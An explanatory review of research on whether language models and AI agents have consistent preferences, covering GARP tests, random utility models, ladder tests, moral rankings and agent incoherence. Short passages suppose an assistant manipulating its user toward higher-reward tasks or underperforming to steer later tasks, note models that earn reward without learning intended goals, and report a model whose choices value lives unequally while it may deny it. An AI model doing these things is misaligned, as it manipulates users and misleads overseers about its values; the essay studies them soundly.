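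Designers might also want a system to violate an axiom. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute duties, such as a duty not to kill. No benefit can outweigh these duties, but they disregard very small risks. In the paper's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber and knows that one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the gun would fire, pulling the trigger would kill her but prevent many other deaths. If it would not, pulling the trigger would only frighten her. Ronnie should not pull the trigger if he knows that the gun would fire, or if he knows that it would not. But if a 1% risk of killing is small enough to disregard, he should pull it when he is unsure, because of the lives he might save. This violates a principle closely related to independence.

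Barrington argues that training need not remove such a pattern. A trainer could punish a system for prescribing a headache pill that kills half the people who take it, even when the patient recovers. The system would then learn to avoid the risk as well as the bad outcome. It would still maximise its expected reward, because the reward depends on the risks it takes. Whether it maximises expected utility therefore depends on whether utility may include those risks or only the final outcome.

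### Other ways to predict what AI will do

Even if the prediction is correct, it may rule out very little, because some utility function fits any behaviour, including a thermostat's, unless we restrict the functions in advance. For this reason, and because of the problems with completeness and computation, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that researchers should not rely mainly on expected utility to understand advanced AI. They suggest starting from how developers train a system, from what is likely to be profitable or to survive competition, or from what a system can compute with limited resources. The first approach was more useful for the programs that ignored the moved coin. Someone who knew that the coin had always been on the right during training might have predicted where the programs would go, which nobody could have done from knowing only that they maximised something.

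Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that designers can choose to build systems without a single overall ranking. They propose tools that have consistent preferences within one task but not across tasks. Giving the system a different reward for each task would not achieve this. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for summarising a document and 4 for fixing a program, and its utility is its total points over time. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask for summaries. If it had a preferential gap between the two tasks, it would prefer a good summary to a bad one and a good repair to a bad one, but would have no preference about which task it got. It would therefore have no reason to do its current task less well in order to influence the next.

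In 2024 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote that most AI systems were tools by default, because they did not represent their own place in the world. This is less true now. Levine notes that AI agents browse the web and carry out complex projects, and that by May 2026 they could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours. Developers who want such agents to have gaps in their preferences will probably have to create those gaps deliberately through training. They would then have to test whether the gaps persist in new situations, since a program can earn full reward in training without learning the preferences its designer intended.

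## Language models: consistent on some tests, inconsistent on others

Experimenters can test a language model more thoroughly than any animal or shopper, because they can give the same model thousands of menus and start afresh each time. Some results support the prediction that more capable systems will choose more consistently, but a model's score often depends on the wording and order of the options.

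### Budget tests on GPT-3.5

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the GARP test to GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for the chooser and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The experimenters ran each version 100 times. The average efficiency index was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for Americans who did the same tasks. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers broke GARP.

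The scores fell when Chen and colleagues presented the same budgets differently. They had originally stated how many units one point would buy. When they instead stated how many points one unit cost, the average index fell to about 0.9 in three versions and to 0.698 when the model was sharing with a stranger. When they listed 11 bundles from each budget line and asked for the best one, the averages fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less.

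Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as a 50–50 split. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always split its points equally would pass GARP perfectly, as the pendulum swinging between two streams of food does. GPT-3.5 did not pass perfectly, so it can't have split its points equally every time.

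### Utilities from forced choices

GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and later studies have tested newer models on a much wider range of options. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

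A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so no fixed ranking fits every answer. Economists describe such choosers with a random utility model, in which each option's utility varies around an average and the chooser picks whichever option is higher at that moment. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the variation follows a normal distribution, which gives

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

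Here *μ* is an option's average utility, *σ*² is its variance, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If the square root equals 1, the model picks the option with the higher average 84% of the time when the averages differ by 1, and 98% of the time when they differ by 2. In any pair, the model picks the option with the higher average more than half the time, so its majority choices cannot form a cycle.

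Mazeika and colleagues fitted these averages and variances to some of each model's choices and used them to predict its other choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles were also rarer in larger models. They made up less than 1% of sampled sets of three for the largest models, whereas random choice would produce 25%. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent systems of value emerge as models grow.

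Part of this coherence depends on how Mazeika and colleagues handled the order of the options. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They interpret always answering "A" as a way to express indifference when the question doesn't allow that answer. They therefore averaged the two orders, which turned such answers into a 50–50 preference and made the utilities fit much better.

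That reading seems sensible, but a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, would produce the same answers. A few extra dollars would distinguish the two explanations, but an extra $7,000 could tip the choice under either, so this example doesn't show which is correct.

### One hundred ladders

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that the earlier tests were too easy. Philosophers have long pointed out that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices shows little. A better test is whether the preferences hold when the reasons behind them get stronger. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

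The experimenters took 100 of the earlier descriptions and had a language model write a set of seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. People reviewed the sets, and a second model checked their order. The tested model then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. For each set and statement, this gave a curve of seven percentages showing how often the model picked each version.

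A curve is orderly if it never falls. For example, 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75, 90 is orderly. If the fifth number were 48, the curve would not be orderly, because the model would have chosen the fifth rung less often than the fourth, although the fifth is better. The table shows the percentage of orderly curves for the models tested both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

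| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5, and helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most. *Revealed Rationality* mentions a similar result by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but fewer when models used more tokens for reasoning. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues wonder whether distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, makes the small one more consistent, but they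 did not test this.

They judge the earlier claim overstated because models that seemed consistent on one kind of question were inconsistent on another. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99% of the time, yet most of its curves contained at least one fall. Chance in the sampling probably explains few of these falls, because the experimenters set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero a model should nearly always repeat its answer to an identical question.

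A curve fails the ladder test if it falls between any two neighbouring rungs, even if the other five steps go up. Seven different percentages in random order would be orderly only once in 5,040 times, so even a score of 41.3% is far above chance. However, a flat curve passes, because it never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were notably flat, and with reasoning it showed a statistically clear trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model. Some of its orderly curves may therefore come from ignoring the improvements rather than responding to them consistently.

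The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A rung's position on the ladder helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back, significantly so for about 95% of ladders. A utility function can therefore summarize a model's choices well even if it gets some small steps wrong. Scale may also have mattered more in the earlier study because it included models with as few as half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Going from a very weak model to a competent one could improve consistency even if going from GPT-5.4 Mini to GPT-5.4 does not.

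### One token as a random utility model

The choice of a single token fits another random utility model exactly, as Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain. Before it produces a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = e^(*uᵢ*/*τ*) / Σⱼ e^(*uⱼ*/*τ*)

Here *uᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *τ* is the temperature. The odds of A against B are therefore e^((*u*_A − *u*_B)/*τ*). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a temperature of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, so the model picks A over B 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the share rises to 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

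We would get the same probabilities if we added a random number to each score and always picked the highest total, provided the random numbers were drawn from a Gumbel distribution and multiplied by *τ*. The economist Daniel McFadden introduced this model for human choices in the 1970s, with utilities instead of scores. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly for models whose developers publish their internals.

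The formula applies to any scores, including those of an untrained network, so the match is not evidence that language models are rational. Within one prompt, every option has a score, so the options always have a transitive order. The model's choices could be inconsistent only across prompts, if an option's score changed with the other options or with its place in the list.

To test this, Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models imaginary investments that differed in their expected return and their risk, measured by the standard deviation of the return. The models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. All 12 gave a higher probability to an investment that had both a higher return and a lower risk. Their other results varied more:

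| Model | Transitivity | Same investment under two labels | Irrelevant third option | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.044 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.488 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 |
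| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 |

A perfect score in the first three columns of numbers is 1, and every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku came close to that on transitivity. The next column comes from menus in which A and B were the same investment. A model that chose A half the time would score 1, and one that chose it 90% of the time would score 0.2. Most models scored close to zero because they nearly always picked the same position. This doesn't matter when the investments are identical, but it could decide the choice between two that are almost equally good. Buchanan and Foster therefore corrected for position before they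 measured transitivity, by averaging each menu with its mirror image.

The column for the irrelevant third option shows what happened when they added an investment with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two. This should not have changed the odds between the original two. A model would score 0.122 if those odds changed by a factor of about 15. Even a change that large may not affect the choice. If the odds fall from 1,000:1 to 65:1, the model still picks the same investment 98% of the time. As with the hummingbirds and the decoy flower, the added option changed the strength of the preference more than its order.

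These results depend on how spread out a model's scores are as well as on its consistency, because any disturbance tends to look larger when the scores are more spread out. The last column gives each model's scale, which is how far its scores move when an investment improves by a fixed amount. Three of the four best results with the irrelevant option came from the three models with the smallest scale. Doubling the temperature would reduce a 15-fold change in the odds to a 4-fold one and raise the result from 0.12 to about 0.41 without changing the underlying scores. The results therefore don't establish that Llama 3.1 (8B) is the most rational of the 12 models.

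The experimenters then estimated each model's attitude to risk with the utility function

V = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²)

where *μ* is the expected return, *σ* is the standard deviation and a larger *β* means more aversion to risk. Every model was averse to risk, but *β* ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one investment returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. For GPT-4o, with a *β* of 0.007, the safer investment has a utility of 4.2 and the riskier one 2.4. For GPT-4o mini, with a *β* of 0.004, the figures are 5.0 and 6.5. Someone who asked for a recommendation without mentioning risk would probably get opposite answers from two models made by the same company.

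### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

Investments differ in only two numbers, which may make them easy to rank. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested transitivity on harder choices. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm, and asked which violation was worse, again without letting the models reason first. The stories covered seven principles at six levels of severity, and the experimenters presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

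In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's majority choice for every pair. That is well above chance, since seven principles make 21 pairs and only about one in 400 possible patterns of choice fits a ranking. But the model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets.

Wasson and colleagues also tested a more general random utility model, in which a chooser has several rankings and draws one at random each time. If the drawn ranking puts X above Y 90% of the time and Y above Z 90% of the time, it must put X above Z at least 80% of the time. A language model that chose X over Y and Y over Z at those rates, but X over Z only 60% of the time, would fail the test even though its majority choices fit a ranking. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed.

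In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the order of the stories changed the model's ranking of the principles, or at least one order produced no ranking. At one level of severity, the swap almost reversed Grok's ranking. Presentation order can also create a false appearance of consistency. If a model always picks the first story, and the experimenters always present loyalty before fairness and fairness before authority, its choices will fit a perfect ranking that only reflects the experimenters' order.

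When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, and all four put physical harm first and loyalty last. For at least three of them, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen:

| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories in one order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
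| Stories in the other order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each of the first two rows contains a cycle, but the average fits the ranking X, Y, Z. Averages could hide cycles in the same way in the other studies that averaged over order, as they could in the worms' choices. Averaging is a reasonable way to test whether the content of the options has any steady influence on a model, but it is misleading as a guide to what the model will choose when a user asks once, in one order.

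### Model, role or prompt?

Even perfectly consistent answers would not show whose preferences they reflect. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as "a human decision maker", so its choices might be based on what it had learned about people. When they gave it roles such as a young child, an elderly person, or someone with only an elementary education, its consistency and estimated preferences changed little, although both usually differ between groups of real people.

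Other roles have had larger effects. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen, which found that assigning a model a specialism, such as economics or biotechnology, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), GPT-4's attitude to gains and losses shifted differently when it played people of different ages than when it advised them. Mazeika and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before their questions to Llama 3.3 and fitted separate utilities for each politician. The correlation between the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, while the correlation between those for Sanders and Donald Trump was only 0.13.

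Ajayi and colleagues describe a dispute about what lies behind such roles. Some researchers think a language model contains many possible characters and no single identity. Others have found that a character corresponds to stable patterns inside the model and is not just a surface performance. Mazeika and colleagues' results give the second view some support, at least for the character users normally meet. GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same across seven languages, and when the prompts contained spelling mistakes, labelled the options differently, or followed long extracts from software projects.

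*Revealed Rationality* recommends giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch. This seems right, because if two different people had made the fruit shopper's two purchases, neither would have been inconsistent. But the experimenter must fix the role beforehand. If she could decide afterwards that the model had changed roles whenever its choices conflicted, no answers would count as inconsistent, just as no choices did when we were free to redescribe the diner's pie.

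Training can change the preferences too. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched both targets. An experimenter therefore measures the preferences of a particular version of a model under particular instructions. A bank that uses a model to recommend investments needs to know the preferences of the version it uses, under the instructions it gives. Someone who wants to know what the model prefers regardless of instructions has to compare many prompts, and may find that few preferences stay the same.

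### From answers to actions

Most of these tests measure stated preferences, because nothing happens as a result of the answer. The schoolchildren who took the GARP test got the snacks they chose, but GPT-4o did not receive the car or the $3,000 it was asked about. The preferences experimenters calculate from forced choices may also differ from what a model says when asked directly. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked.

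They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility slightly more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore help predict answers to another kind of question, but not reliably, and naming a painting is not an action. Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that the values that models report do not predict their later judgments.

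Many language models now work as agents. One that repairs software reads the code, makes a change, runs a test and tries something else if the test fails. It is a flexible agent, but it could do all this without having a consistent ranking of outcomes.

The closest evidence on how steadily such agents behave comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes:

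error = bias² + variance

"Incoherence" here means the share of an agent's error that comes from variance. Suppose two agents repeatedly repair a program that has to pass two tests. The first agent's repair always passes the first test and fails the second, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0%. The second agent's repair also fails one test each time, but is equally likely to fail either one. Half of its error is variance, so its incoherence is 50%.

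Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen 3 family on scientific questions, software repairs and other tasks. They measured incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and found that it rose the longer the models reasoned or acted. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more actions than usual were more incoherent than those with fewer, although their average scores were similar. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

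Hägele and colleagues also found that giving a model a larger allowance for reasoning slightly reduced its incoherence in most cases, which is consistent with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning usually made choices more orderly. The errors varied most when a model, without being given a larger allowance, reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same question. Unusually long reasoning may be a sign that the model is having difficulty, rather than the cause of the difficulty.

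Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But in their tasks, the training objective was close to what the designers intended. When the objective is not close to that intention, as with the programs that ran past the coin, the researchers expect bias to make up most of the error in capable models.

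Their incoherence also differs from the economist's inconsistency. The diner whose preferences form a cycle may give the same answers every day, so her choices have no variance, but no utility function fits them. Someone who is indifferent between two dishes and tosses a coin may choose differently from day to day without being inconsistent. An agent's results may also vary because it lacks skill. It could always prefer a working program to a broken one and still break a different part of the program on each attempt.

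An experimenter could test a working agent for a consistent ranking in much the same way as the worms were tested. She could give it a fixed number of actions to divide between two jobs, such as fixing faults in a program and making it run faster, and vary how much each action achieves. If the agent understood these rates, she could check whether its choices satisfied GARP. She would have to keep its instructions the same throughout and not tell it how to balance the two jobs, because the choices of an agent told to put faults first would reveal only its user's preference.
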